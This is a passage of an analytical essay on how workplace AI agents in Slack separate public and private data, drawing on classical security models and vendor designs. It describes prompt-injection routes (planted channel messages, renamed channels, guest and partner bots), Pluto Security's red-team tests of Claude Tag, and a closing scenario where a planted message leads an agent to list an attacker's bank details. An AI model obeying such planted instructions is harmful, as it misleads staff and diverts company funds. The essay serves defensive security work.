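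The computer belonged to Tymshare, which sold computing time to other businesses. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that directory, and let it overwrite the billing data.

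Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its user and Tymshare, and no way to keep them apart. The code for writing the output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Adding checks made the system harder to understand. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the program holding them to use it. Users could then give the compiler only files they could write to themselves.

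A mixed-access agent with its own accounts is in much the same position as the compiler. The new employee who learned the venue price from the legal team's contract used the agent's access by asking it a question. With prompt injection, an attacker can use that access without asking the agent anything, as long as the agent reads the attacker's text while working for someone else.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because programmers can't fully fix this flaw in them as they can in ordinary software. He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a simple approach that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

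Any member of the company may have written the text in its public channels, so by this standard an agent that reads them should have no more access than the least privileged member. Limiting the agent to public channels achieves this for read access. Every full member can already open everything the agent can, so none of them can gain access by going through it.

The same scope limits what an agent can read, but it doesn't stop people from using the agent's permission to write. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing data, and a limit on what it could read would not have prevented that. If Jordan's agent can edit a budget that most employees cannot, anyone who can instruct the agent may be able to change the budget.

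### Two classical models of security

In the 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Computer scientists formalised the problem in two models, one for protecting secrets and one for protecting data from improper changes. Together, the models show that a public-only rule can protect secrets but doesn't prevent improper changes.

#### Bell and LaPadula: secrecy

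Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information and insisted on "absolute rather than probabilistic" answers about whether one could occur. Their model gives a security level to every subject, meaning a user or a running program, and to every object, such as a file. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates its two conditions:

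- **Simple security property:** a subject may read an object only if the subject's clearance is at least as high as the object's classification.
- **\*-property (pronounced "star property"):** an untrusted subject may write to an object only if the object's classification is at least as high as the level at which the subject is currently working. It may read only at or below that level.

Course notes from Portland State University (2008) give the usual slogans for the Bell-LaPadula model, "no read up" and "no write down". Bell and LaPadula added the second rule because a malicious program with permission to read a secret could copy it into a less secret file. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, allowed exceptions only for subjects shown not to do this. No one can yet show that a language model won't do it, so an agent counts as an untrusted subject.

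The audience rule is a version of the \*-property, or "no write down". Suppose that one channel ranks at least as high as another if everyone who may read the first may also read the second. The legal channel then ranks above the public channels. The \*-property lets an agent write only to channels that rank at least as high as every source it has read, so everyone who can read its reply must also be entitled to read those sources. An agent that has read the legal channel therefore may not answer in a public one.

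A public-only agent works at the lowest level in the company, so it has no lower channel to write to and satisfies the \*-property in any channel that only full members can read. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) observes that, under these conditions, information can only move upward, even if the subjects moving it cannot be trusted.

#### Biba: integrity

Kenneth Biba wrote that 1977 report for MITRE to deal with a problem the Bell-LaPadula model left open. His example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many people need to read it, so it can't be very secret, but the military would depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements. Biba therefore gave subjects and objects a separate level for integrity, or how far others can rely on them.

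Biba's strict integrity policy reverses the two secrecy conditions. A subject s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), and may write to it only if i(o) ≤ i(s), where i is the integrity level (notation from Young's *Modeling Integrity*). So a trusted program must not read unreliable data, and an unreliable program must not change trusted data.

A public-only agent can easily break this policy. Suppose an attacker falsely posts in a public channel that the launch has moved to another building, and the agent changes the address in the launch plan. The agent has revealed no secret, but the guests will go to the wrong place.

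Combining sources can only narrow the group of people allowed to read all of them and widen the group who could influence the agent's reply. At the company of 400, any member can post in a public channel, so at least 400 people could influence even a public-only agent. The members of the legal and project channels are already among them, so removing the agent's access to those channels excludes no potential attacker. The restriction would help only with private sources that strangers can write to, such as an employee's inbox.

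*Integrity*, Purdue University's lecture notes on Biba's model, points out that a program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but can introduce unreliable information without reading anything.

Biba also considered a policy much like the one David C recommends. This policy, called "low-water mark", lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least reliable thing it has read, and the program may then change only objects at that level or below. MITRE's report calls the result "rather disagreeable", because a program could lose permission to change files it needed, and the only remedy was to restart it. Under this policy, Jordan's agent would lose permission to edit the launch plan as soon as it read a public channel.

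Researchers still use both models for agents. *SPA* (2026), for example, follows Bell and LaPadula on where sensitive data may go and Biba on which data may influence an action. A company that adopts a public-only rule gets the first kind of protection but needs a separate control for the second.

### A limit that administrators can check

Biba's report also describes a reference monitor, a component that decides whether to allow each access to data. It must check every access, resist unauthorised changes, and provably enforce its policy. For messages stored in Slack, the scopes meet at least part of this standard, since Slack enforces them outside the model. Customers must trust that Slack's code is correct, but the policy it enforces is only a short list of permissions.

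An administrator can read the agent's list of Slack scopes in a minute and confirm that it includes `search:read.public` but not `search:read.private`, `groups:history` or the scopes for direct messages. They can then test whether the agent's token can retrieve a message from a private channel. They would also have to check the agent's access to Drive and other connected systems, and whether its memory contains notes from private channels. They can do all this without guessing how an attacker might phrase an instruction.

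Other defences are harder to verify. Data loss prevention tools scan outgoing text for patterns that suggest personal or financial details. Bhatt and colleagues point out that these tools cannot detect whether a reply draws on a document its recipient isn't allowed to open.

Labels on data can record that information, but someone has to assign and track them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes ordinary access control as a yes-or-no gate. Labelling also requires deciding which parts of a model's context to track separately, which is difficult because the model processes text from several sources as one stream. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes that a reply use only sources whose labels allow them to be sent to its destination. A mixed-access agent would then need correct labels on its search results, tool outputs and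 stored memories. A public-only agent would not need this tracking because all its sources would have the same label.

The restriction also still applies when a company changes models or an attacker finds a better technique. In August 2026 Anthropic published strong results from prompt injection tests of its newer models. Willison welcomed them but wanted more independent confirmation. He wrote that he was inspired to "double down" on finding a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

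## How do current workplace agents separate public from private channels?

The main vendors of workplace agents let them use private channels. Anthropic's Claude Tag, OpenAI's workspace agents and Notion's custom agents can all work there, and Glean, which sells search across a company's documents, lets its assistant use private sources for some answers. Each vendor sets different limits on what information an agent can carry from one place to another.

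### Claude Tag attaches access to channels

Anthropic gives Claude Tag a separate identity in each private channel and one shared identity for all the public channels in a workspace. Its identity in a legal channel cannot open code that an administrator granted only to the engineers' channel, and its identity in the engineers' channel cannot open the legal documents.

Administrators assemble this access in bundles, which can contain credentials for outside services, code repositories, plug-ins and instructions. They can attach a bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. A channel also inherits every bundle attached to its workspace or to all of Slack.

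Suppose the company of 400 connects its issue tracker to the whole workspace and its contracts folder to the lawyers' private channel. Claude can look up issues from any channel, but only the six people in the legal channel can ask it about a contract. A company can also give Claude different permissions for the same service in different channels. In Anthropic's example, Claude can read the data warehouse from a general channel but can write to it only from the data team's private channel.

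Inheritance makes it hard to give one channel less access than the rest. When two bundles hold credentials for the same service, Anthropic's software uses the credentials from the bundle attached closest to the channel. But it combines repositories, so a channel gets every repository in every bundle that reaches it. An administrator who attaches all the company's code to the workspace can't limit the interns' channel to one repository. They would have to keep the workspace bundle small and add repositories channel by channel.

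Each request from the sandbox passes through what Anthropic calls Agent Proxy. The proxy adds the credential at the boundary, so the model never holds it, and blocks requests to addresses that no rule allows.

This design does not check the asker's own permissions, so a new employee can ask Claude about a contract they could not open themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic said it planned an optional layer under which Claude would act only if both the channel's access and the asker's permissions allowed it. The new employee could then no longer get the answer by asking, but would still see it if a lawyer with permission asked in the same channel, so administrators would still have to limit the channel's access to what all its readers may see.

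### Anyone who joins a public channel gets its access

Anthropic warns administrators that when they attach a bundle to a public channel, "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control". If the bundle for #launch-week includes the contracts folder, the 19 current members can use the folder through Claude, and any of the other 381 employees can join without approval and use it too. Anthropic advises keeping powerful credentials in private channels.

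Administrators can also attach a bundle by name pattern. With a rule for `inc-*`, Claude joins each new public channel whose name starts with "inc-" and gets the incident team's access there. This saves time during an outage, when people open channels in a hurry. But anyone who can rename a channel can make it match the pattern, so Anthropic recommends keeping powerful credentials out of broad patterns.

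By default, anyone in a connected workspace can give Claude work, even without a Claude account. An owner can limit this to people in the company's Claude organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to people whose role includes permission to do so. The role setting is easy to misread because every built-in role includes this permission, so it blocks only people whom an administrator has moved to a custom role without it.

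Claude now reads replies in active threads from employees who are blocked from giving it work, but it is supposed to treat them only as context and not act on them. In July 2026, it could see that such a reply had arrived but not what it said, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. The change probably improves Claude's answers, since a blocked colleague may have information it needs, but it also exposes the model to another source of untrusted content.

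### What Claude Tag can read in Slack

Claude can read a channel's full history only after someone adds it to that channel. It can search the workspace's public channels by keyword, including those it has not joined. It cannot search a private channel from outside that channel, even if it is a member.

In July 2026 administrators could not narrow the search. Anthropic has since added a setting that limits it to channels Claude is in, but advises most organisations to keep the wider search because answers can otherwise miss context the team expects. The narrower setting would prevent the search from reaching a message planted in a forgotten channel that Claude had not joined. However, any member can normally invite Claude into a public channel, so an attacker with an account could create one and invite Claude. An administrator can block channels by name, but an attacker can choose a name the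 block does not cover.

By default, Claude does not answer in a channel that includes a guest. An administrator can allow it to answer with only the access attached to that channel, without the workspace's bundles, instructions or notes. If a guest joins while Claude is working, the next message from a member restarts the conversation with this reduced access. An owner can restore the rest of its access, but Claude still will not search the workspace or read other channels while a guest is there. Anthropic explains that the results might include content the guest cannot see, and gives the same reason for why Claude never searches private channels.

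Anthropic's software applies a simple version of the audience rule. It checks whether the channel includes an outsider and, if so, removes whole categories of source. This is cruder than comparing every source with every reader, but it is easy to verify.

In July 2026, Claude did not work in Slack Connect channels, which are shared with other companies. Anthropic now lets administrators turn it on in such a channel, with its access limited to that channel. The partner company's staff can then direct Claude to use any connector attached to the channel itself, and can read and change the channel's notes.

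When Claude works in the lawyers' private channel, it can also read public channels, so a message planted in public could reach the model while it handles a contract. Claude posts its answer where only the lawyers can read it, which protects against ordinary oversharing but doesn't help the model distinguish which text to trust.

A person can also ask Claude in one channel to post in another public channel that it has joined. If they ask from a direct message, they must approve the post first. If they ask in a channel, Anthropic says a line under the post names that channel and the person Claude is posting for. A company that relies on private channels should test whether Claude will post content from them elsewhere, because the line appears only once the content has been posted.

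### Memory moves from public to private, but not back

Claude keeps notes on what it learns so that people do not have to explain the same thing in every thread. Anthropic divides these into channel notes, which Claude reads only in the channel they belong to, and workspace notes, which it reads in every channel.

Claude can save workspace notes and channel notes from a public channel. From a private channel, it can read the workspace notes but can save only to that channel's own notes. If people in the public channel #launch-week agree that all reports should use tables, Claude can save this as a workspace note and follow it in the finance team's private channel. If the finance team mentions a planned acquisition there, Claude can save that for later conversations in the same channel but cannot add it to the workspace notes, which it also reads in #launch-week.

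This arrangement follows Bell and LaPadula's "no write down" rule. Claude decides what to save, and it may put a note from a public channel in the wrong store, but this reveals no secret to full members because they could already read the original message. The arrangement protects integrity less well than confidentiality. Any member can add to the workspace notes from a public channel, and Claude also reads those notes in private channels, so a false note could affect the finance team's work.

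When a private channel becomes public, Claude's notes now stay with the channel, and Claude keeps using them. In the earlier version, which Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* described in July 2026, the notes did not move with the channel, and new sessions no longer read them. The current approach is more convenient for the team, but anyone who joins the newly public channel can ask Claude what it remembers. The finance team would therefore need to check Claude's notes before making its channel public.

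Workspace notes saved while a channel was public stay in the shared store after the channel becomes private, until an owner deletes them by hand.

### Direct messages and personal connectors

In a one-to-one direct message, Claude uses the person's own account and connectors (links to services such as email or a calendar). Only the person asking sees the reply, so checking that person's permissions is enough.

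There are two exceptions. A group direct message works like a channel, and Claude uses its own accounts and the workspace's bundles. A member who has not connected a Claude account can message Claude for a limited time, and Claude then uses the access it would have in a new channel created by that member.

When Anthropic introduced this design, it argued that a shared channel could never become a side door into someone's private documents because Claude used no personal credentials there. It has since added a way to use them. If Jordan asks in #launch-week for a free half-hour on his calendar, Claude sends a prompt that only Jordan can see, asking whether it may use his connector. As Anthropic explains, he has three choices:

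- **Allow:** Claude uses the connector and posts the result, unless a check flags the content as sensitive.
- **Allow with review:** Jordan sees every result before Claude posts it.
- **Don't allow:** Claude does not use the connector for this request.

Claude does the detailed work in a session that only Jordan can open. If Sam replies in the thread, Claude can treat his message as information about the task, but Sam cannot use Jordan's calendar.

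The sensitivity check looks for passwords, pay, legal advice, health information, unannounced plans and similar material. Anthropic calls it a screen and not a guarantee, and says it doesn't test whether others in the channel have the same access as the asker. An ordinary project document that only four people may open could therefore pass the check and be posted in a channel the whole company can read.

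With personal connectors, the person asking has to apply the audience rule. Jordan may know which documents are confidential, but he would also have to remember that 400 people can read a channel with 19 members. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require people to review every result. Anthropic offers no setting to turn the feature off for a whole organisation, so a company that wants to keep a service out of channels has to restrict the connector.

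### What held in Pluto Security's tests

In July 2026 Pluto Security tested many of these boundaries in a live Slack workspace that it controlled. Pluto sells software for securing employees' use of AI, so it benefits when companies worry about agents, but it also published results that favoured Anthropic. Its researchers planted harmless marker facts (canaries) and watched where they reappeared. They also checked whether Claude changed code repositories or contacted web addresses that they had set up.

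When tested, Claude did not reveal a private channel's contents outside that channel. A non-member asked Claude from another channel to summarise the private channel, and Claude replied that it could not find it. Claude also refused a member who asked from outside the channel. The researchers tried reading the history directly, searching the workspace, asking Claude what it remembered and supplying the channel's internal ID, but none of these methods worked. When the member asked inside the channel, Claude read the messages normally.

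This is stricter than checking the asker's permissions, which would have let the member in. It also keeps the answer from other people who could have read it where the member asked. But a lawyer who wants help with the legal channel has to ask there.

Claude's memory crossed between public channels, but a fact saved in a private channel did not appear in a public one. One person saved a canary fact in a public channel. Another person, who had never joined that channel, asked about the fact in a different public channel and received it word for word, with a link to the original message. When Pluto later asked a broad question that did not mention the fact, Claude volunteered it and added that other people had recently asked about it.

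The link to the original message suggests this was less serious than it sounds, since a full member could have opened that channel without Claude. The mention of other people's questions is more troubling, because an employee might not expect colleagues to learn what they had asked about. Claude had also told the person who saved the fact that it would be available "in this channel".

Anthropic has changed the memory design since these tests. Public channels now have their own notes in addition to the shared notes, and Claude does not read workspace notes when a guest is present. So the same experiment might give a different result today if Claude saved the fact as a channel note. The documentation still includes the public-to-private rules that Pluto tested.

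Pluto also planted instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues, project documentation and a configuration file that Claude loads automatically from a repository. Claude refused every harmful instruction, but the researchers cautioned that they had tried a limited number of attacks and that a model can respond differently next time. Pluto did not report enough trials to estimate a failure rate. Unlike these refusals, the limits on private search and memory do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

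Another finding was that once an administrator had granted access, any channel member could set up a daily job with one sentence, without anyone's approval, and it would run with the channel's credentials. When Claude created a GitHub issue, the action did not appear in the network log that Anthropic offers administrators, because that log excludes traffic to GitHub and to tools connected through MCP. A company would have to look in GitHub's own logs to find it.

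Pluto Security noted in a companion guide that Claude Tag's setup window recommended connecting the whole workspace and displayed the single-channel option less prominently. An administrator in a hurry could easily give every public channel access that only one team needed.

### OpenAI, Glean and Notion

A company's employees can build OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT and then deploy them to Slack. An agent in ChatGPT can use the connections of the person running it, but in Slack it generally can't, because Slack has no way to pause the work while each person logs in. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that agents in Slack rely on shared connections or on ones the builder configured.

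An OpenAI agent in a channel therefore raises the same problem as Claude Tag, since people may gain access through it that they lack themselves, but the builder has more of the responsibility than with Claude Tag. A finance analyst could connect an agent to the budget, deploy it to a public help channel and set it to answer all relevant messages. Administrators can prevent this by controlling who may publish agents with shared connections and who may use agents in Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* explains that someone must add the ChatGPT Agents app to a private channel before anyone can use an agent there.

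OpenAI keeps a separate memory for each channel where an agent works and does not combine it with memory from ChatGPT. This avoids the crossing between channels that Pluto observed in Claude Tag, but it also means the agent cannot use what it learns in one channel when it works in another. OpenAI also requires a person to approve actions that change something, such as editing a document, unless the builder chooses otherwise. Approval can stop an unwanted edit, but not a reply that reveals too much if the agent only had to read the budget to write it.

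Glean comes closest to enforcing the audience rule for ordinary employees. Its Public Mode lets the assistant post replies that a whole channel can see. According to Glean's *Manage permissions and security*, those replies can use only content that anyone in the organisation can search for or that is open to the public. This excludes private documents and documents that anyone with the link can open. Glean does not answer in channels that include people from outside the company, and customers can't change this.

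Someone who needs more can select "Find more information". Glean then writes a second answer, visible only to that person, from restricted sources they are allowed to read. In Glean's example, a question about a migration project gets an answer in the channel based on project documents, Jira tickets and public Slack discussions. That answer leaves out notes about at-risk customers and messages in a private channel. The asker can still post the private answer in the thread by hand.

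This gives the asker an approved way to reach information that an agent limited to public sources would leave out, but they have to suspect that the first answer is incomplete. The protection also depends on administrators, who choose which sources can contribute to public replies. According to Glean's *Enable Public Mode*, a company can set a Glean agent in Slack to use "User data" instead. The agent then works with the asker's permissions, which don't depend on who else is in the channel.

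Notion, which makes software for company documents and projects, announced on 1 May 2026 that its custom agents could now read and reply in private Slack channels (*Add Custom Agents to private Slack channels*). A company must first enable access to private content, and an agent then sees only the private channels that people invite it to.

Invitations are easy to understand, and they let people who know what a channel contains decide whether to admit the agent. But they control only what the agent reads. If the same agent joins the legal channel and the project channel, the company needs another control to keep legal messages out of the agent's replies to the project team. One option is to create a separate agent for each team.

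On Slack's most expensive plan, administrators can block Slack's own AI features from reading particular channels, both private channels and sensitive public ones. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases and lists* notes that the setting restricts only reading, so people can still use Slackbot, Slack's assistant, to send messages to those channels.

### How much access should a channel have?

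Anthropic argues for generous access on the grounds that an agent can combine a Slack thread, a document in Drive, a support ticket and a data warehouse query into one answer that no single tool could provide. By this argument, an agent that loses one source loses both the facts in it and every connection between those facts and the other sources. Anthropic offers no measurements to support this, and it bills customers for the work Claude does in channels.

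The article's practical advice is more cautious than its argument. It recommends that administrators start with a basic set of connections in a few channels, read the audit trail and add "one deliberate grant at a time".

Tenable, a security company that has a partnership with Anthropic, argues in *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) that Slack administrators now make access decisions whenever they attach a bundle or let someone into a channel. It recommends giving each channel only the connections its tasks need, reviewing the bundle and the membership together, and letting only named administrators add people to channels with sensitive access.

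According to Tenable, when an administrator connects a service such as Google Drive, the bundle reuses that administrator's credential. An administrator who logs in with their own account could therefore make their own files available to everyone in the channel. A dedicated account with access to only one folder avoids this, but the administrator has to create it first.

Tenable had submitted a report to Anthropic on 30 June 2026 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Anthropic explained how the access model works in a reply the same day, and later passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team. Tenable's article describes a design that administrators can misconfigure, but it doesn't describe a way for an attacker to break it.

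Tenable also recommends using each person's own permissions where the task allows. This works best in direct messages, where nobody else sees the answer.

Tenable and Anthropic both advise keeping powerful credentials in private channels, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. Tenable has the better argument for public channels, because any access granted there goes to the whole company. Anthropic's argument is stronger for documents that every employee can already open and for small teams whose members all have the same permissions, because generous access in those cases doesn't let anyone read a document they couldn't already read.

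### What a public-only agent would miss

Jordan's status report listed the venue contract as waiting on the legal team since the 2nd. Suppose the lawyers had signed it the day before but said so only in their private channel. A public-only agent would still report the contract as open, and nothing it had read would show that the answer was out of date. Jordan might delay the invitations for no reason.

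Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) explains that agents build their understanding entirely from text they can search, so they miss any decision made in a restricted document. The agent can at least say which sources it searched. Jordan would then know to ask a lawyer before relying on the answer, much as Glean's users know they can request a private follow-up.

The restriction also keeps agents from helping the teams with the most sensitive work. Lawyers could save hours by having an agent compare supplier contracts, and a personnel team could use one to check a policy against past cases. An agent that replied only in the team's private channel could do this within the audience rule, but a company-wide public-only rule forbids this use along with the risky ones. The public-only rule does prevent a planted message from influencing the agent while it reads the contracts,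 which private replies alone do not.

The size of this loss depends on how much of a company's work happens in private. Anthropic, Slack and Shopify have all written about working with agents in the open, but none gives a figure for that share. It probably varies widely between teams, since a software team can discuss most bugs in public while a personnel team can discuss very little. A company could estimate its own share by counting messages, but it would be more useful to ask which questions its employees would want an agent to answer from private channels.

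People may respond to the restriction by making private channels public. Anthropic already recommends that companies make new channels public within the organisation by default and choose a few broad security boundaries instead of deciding document by document. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's chief product officer, calls a private channel a blind spot for agents and recommends opening everyday work while keeping sensitive material closed. Anthropic and Slack both sell products that become more useful when customers follow this advice.

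The advice is reasonable for routine work, since many private channels contain nothing secret. DeLanghe says that once a company has separated its sensitive material, people move to direct messages mainly because they don't like others seeing their unfinished work. But a team that makes an old private channel public to get the agent's help may forget what is in it. A rule meant to protect private information could then lead people to share some of it with the whole company.

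Others may take the work to a tool the company has not approved. A lawyer who cannot use the Slack agent could paste a contract into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no logs and no control over the text. It is uncertain how often a public-only rule would cause this. Anthropic reports that people run "fleets of personal AIs on the side" when their team has not given its agents clear roles, and they would have a similar reason to do so if the agent could not read the relevant files. An approved private option, such as direct messages with the user's own permissions, would reduce the temptation.

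### Working where colleagues can see

Shopify's agent, River, answers only in public channels, partly so that employees can learn from each other. If someone sends it a direct message, it declines and suggests creating a public channel, according to Tobi Lütke's *Learning on the Shop floor* (2026). Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, works with River in his own public channel, where more than 100 people react to threads, add context or help with reviews.

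He describes a support engineer who watched a colleague use River to find the right log query and did the same the next day. He argues that when an agent works in a private window, only the person at the keyboard learns from it. He also reports that the share of River's code changes that Shopify accepted rose from 36 to 77 percent in two months, without a change of model. He credits the increase to employees who saw where River got stuck and wrote down the information it lacked.

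Shopify's engineers later counted 59,918 River sessions in 5,170 channels over 30 days, or about 12 per channel, involving the work of more than 7,000 people. Employees were therefore using the agent across the company, not just in a few demonstration channels. The figures show that many people will work with an agent in public, but they do not measure how much work employees kept away from River because it was confidential. Shopify also had no comparable group using a private agent, and such a group might have seen some of the same improvement in accepted code.

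Working in public channels also lets colleagues correct an agent's mistakes. If Claude posts its out-of-date report in #launch-week, a lawyer who reads it can reply that the venue contract has been signed. The lawyer decides what to disclose, and Claude never needs access to the legal channel. This only works if someone who knows the answer reads the report.

River's rule limits where people can use it but doesn't limit what it can read. It can query Shopify's data warehouse and inspect records from the company's live systems, then post the results where every employee can find them. That is safe only if every employee is allowed to see what it finds. A company whose warehouse contained salaries or medical claims would have to keep those records away from an agent that answers in public channels. The case for giving an agent only sources that everyone can read gets stronger as more people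 can see its work.

The table below compares these designs with a strictly public-only agent:

| Agent | What it can use in a reply the whole channel sees | How people can use it with private material | What the design gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Tag | Public channels, that channel's messages and the access attached to it | Add it to a private channel, send a direct message or approve a personal connector | A check on whether each person asking could open the source |
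| ChatGPT workspace agents | The channel's context and the agent's shared connections | Deploy it to a private channel | The same check, and learning shared between channels |
| Glean in Public Mode | Content open to the whole organisation | Request a follow-up that only the asker sees | Complete answers in the channel |
| Notion custom agents | Sources the company has connected, including channels the agent can read | Invite it to a private channel | A fixed reading limit, since each invitation widens it |
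| Shopify's River | Code, company data and public conversations | No private conversations | Help with work that colleagues should not see |
| Public-only agent | Public channels | None | Private context and help with confidential work |

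## What can go wrong when an agent reads only public channels?

Even if the 400-person company successfully limits Jordan's agent to public channels, the agent can still find a password someone posted in a public channel, show its answers to people outside the company, or follow a planted instruction to change a record. It can also cause an accident without being attacked.

### Secrets in public channels

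People often paste credentials into chat because they are in a hurry. For example, an engineer whose service has failed asks for the database password, and a colleague posts it in the thread. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, says teams tend to forget such messages once the problem is over, while the threads remain for years.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) reports that 2.4 percent of the Slack channels it analysed contained at least one secret, meaning a password, key or similar credential. Its customers had about 1,500 channels per workspace, so about 36 channels in each workspace contained a secret. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 28 percent of the internal incidents recorded in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. GitGuardian rated 56.7 percent of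 these as critical, compared with 43.7 percent of incidents found only in code. Chat messages appear without the review that colleagues usually give code before accepting it.

GitGuardian's Slack figure does not separate public channels from private ones. People may be more careful in public. GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2 percent of internal code repositories but only 5.6 percent of public ones, and it thinks developers take less care when they don't expect outsiders to look. However, a public Slack channel is also internal to the company, so employees may take as little care there as in internal repositories.

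Nightfall AI's *2026 AI Agent Risk Report* (2026) gives a rougher estimate, from another vendor and based on 2024 data. It found about 8 passwords per 100 employees per week across the tools Nightfall monitored, 8 percent of them in Slack. At that rate, a company of 400 employees would have two or three new passwords in Slack each week.

These figures cover credentials, many of which software can recognise by their format. Customer details and personnel matters are harder to count, because a sentence about a colleague's illness follows no fixed pattern. Companies sometimes expose such information to their own staff by mistake. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes one case. Meta's chief technology officer afterwards told employees that the program had not met the standards in its own privacy review.

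Attackers also search chat for passwords and keys that staff have shared in private or public channels, a technique catalogued in MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials*. An attacker who controls an employee's account can use a public-only agent to search public channels faster. The agent's token is also useful to an attacker. In 2016, Detectify's *Slack bot token leakage exposing business critical information* explained how someone with a suitable Slack token could gather everything in a team's public channels. Slack has since divided its permissions more finely, but an agent that answers questions about the whole company still needs permission to search widely.

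Limiting the agent to public channels does not protect a password that someone has already posted in one. The company has to revoke the password, and many organisations are slow to do so. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that people had leaked on public GitHub in 2022 and that had worked then, and more than 64 percent still worked.

Deleting a message from Slack does not remove it from the transcripts Anthropic keeps of Claude Tag's work if they already include it. According to Anthropic, in July 2026 anyone in the channel could open the record of a session and see every tool call. A password that Claude found but left out of its reply could therefore still be visible in the record of its search.

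### Search and the loss of obscurity

Most old messages in public channels used to be safe in practice because nobody would find them. Any of the 400 employees could read them, but first had to know which channel to open or which words to search for.

AI search removes much of that difficulty. Slack lets people ask a question in their own words and get a short answer drawn from messages and files. Suppose an engineer wrote, "the old staging login still works, it's Marigold-88". A keyword search for "database password" would miss this message, which contains neither word. An agent can try "login", "credentials" and "staging", read the surrounding thread and work out what the message refers to. When a new employee asks how to get into the test database, the agent may post the password.

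The new employee already had permission to read the message, but the agent makes it easier to find. A rule based on permissions does not address that change. Restricting the agent to public channels may even contribute to the problem, since a company that considers those channels safe has little reason to limit how the agent searches them.

An agent can also work out something that nobody posted. Suppose the payments team has eight engineers, and these three messages are in public channels:

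| Channel | Message | Engineers it could describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| #payments | One of our engineers is on medical leave until June, so the release moves to July | 8 |
| #on-call | Ana and Tom are off the rota from March to June | 2 |
| #conferences | Great talk by Tom in Lisbon yesterday | 1 |

Sam asks the agent why Ana is off the rota. The agent assumes that the person on leave is the one who left the rota, rules out Tom because he was working in Lisbon, and replies that Ana is on medical leave. No message links Ana to an illness. A colleague could have reached the same conclusion, but only by suspecting a connection and searching three channels.

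The audience rule would allow this reply, because all 400 employees may read each message. The rule only compares permissions, so it misses what the messages reveal together.

The agent's conclusion could also be wrong. Ana may be on a training course, and the engineer on leave may never have been on the rota. The agent would then have spread a false rumour about Ana's health, with three real messages as evidence.

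A reading limit helps only if one of the necessary facts is private. If the manager had announced the medical leave in the payments team's private channel, a public-only agent would have known that Ana was off the rota but not why. A mixed-access agent could have read the announcement and completed the inference.

### When "public" does not mean everyone

A public-only agent follows the audience rule automatically as long as only full members can read its replies. That condition fails when a guest is in the channel. Suppose a freelance photographer is a guest in #launch-week. Sam asks the agent what discount the company's largest customer gets, and the agent finds the answer in #pricing, which all 400 employees can open but the photographer cannot. It posts the answer in #launch-week, where she reads it.

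Claude Tag's limits on guest channels prevent this mistake. A company that builds its own agent has to add a similar check, because an agent with only the public search permission could make the same mistake without exceeding its access.

Checking who is in the channel when the agent replies does not fully solve the problem. Slack lets guests see the message and file history of any channel they can access. If the agent posts the discount on Monday and an administrator adds the photographer on Friday, she can scroll back and read it. To prevent this, the administrator would have to review the agent's old replies before adding her, or give her a new channel with no history.

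Guests can also influence what the agent does. If an administrator allows Claude to work in a channel with guests, a guest can have it use the connectors and code repositories attached to that channel, though Anthropic doesn't let guests approve permission requests. A guest can also ask Claude to change the channel's notes, which employees may rely on after the guest has left.

Sharing a channel with another company can also give outsiders access to company data. Suppose an administrator attached a sales database to #launch-week months ago, and the company now shares the channel with its event agency. Claude can't continue threads from before the channel was shared, and the channel's scheduled jobs stop. But the database stays attached, so the agency's staff can use it through Claude if Claude is switched on there. Anthropic advises administrators to check a channel's connectors and notes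 before sharing it.

The agency may also have its own bots. Claude doesn't reply to them in a shared channel, but it reads their messages as context. An attacker who controls one of the agency's systems could therefore add text to Claude's context without having an account at either company.

Private channels can also become public. Only a workspace's owners, or the owners and administrators of a larger Slack organisation, can make this change. The agent can then search messages that people wrote expecting only a few readers. Slack warns that files in the channel also become public, and stay public even if someone makes the channel private again.

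Even a group direct message can become public in two steps. Its members can turn it into a private channel. According to the University of Michigan's *Slack* support page, they cannot reverse this, and anyone who joins the channel can see every earlier message. If an owner later makes the channel public, the agent can search the original direct messages.

A company can reduce this risk by opening a new public channel and leaving the old one private. The team loses some convenience because the agent cannot consult the earlier discussion, but nobody has to remember what was in it.

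### What a planted instruction can still do

An attacker who cannot get private data out of an agent may still be able to make it spread or record false information, which damages integrity in Biba's sense.

Suppose an attacker takes over an employee's account and posts in a quiet public channel that the launch caterer has new bank details. A week later Jordan asks the agent for a list of payments due, and the agent includes the new account number. The finance team might have questioned an unexpected email with new bank details, but this list comes from the company's own agent at Jordan's request. If nobody calls the caterer to check, the company pays the attacker.

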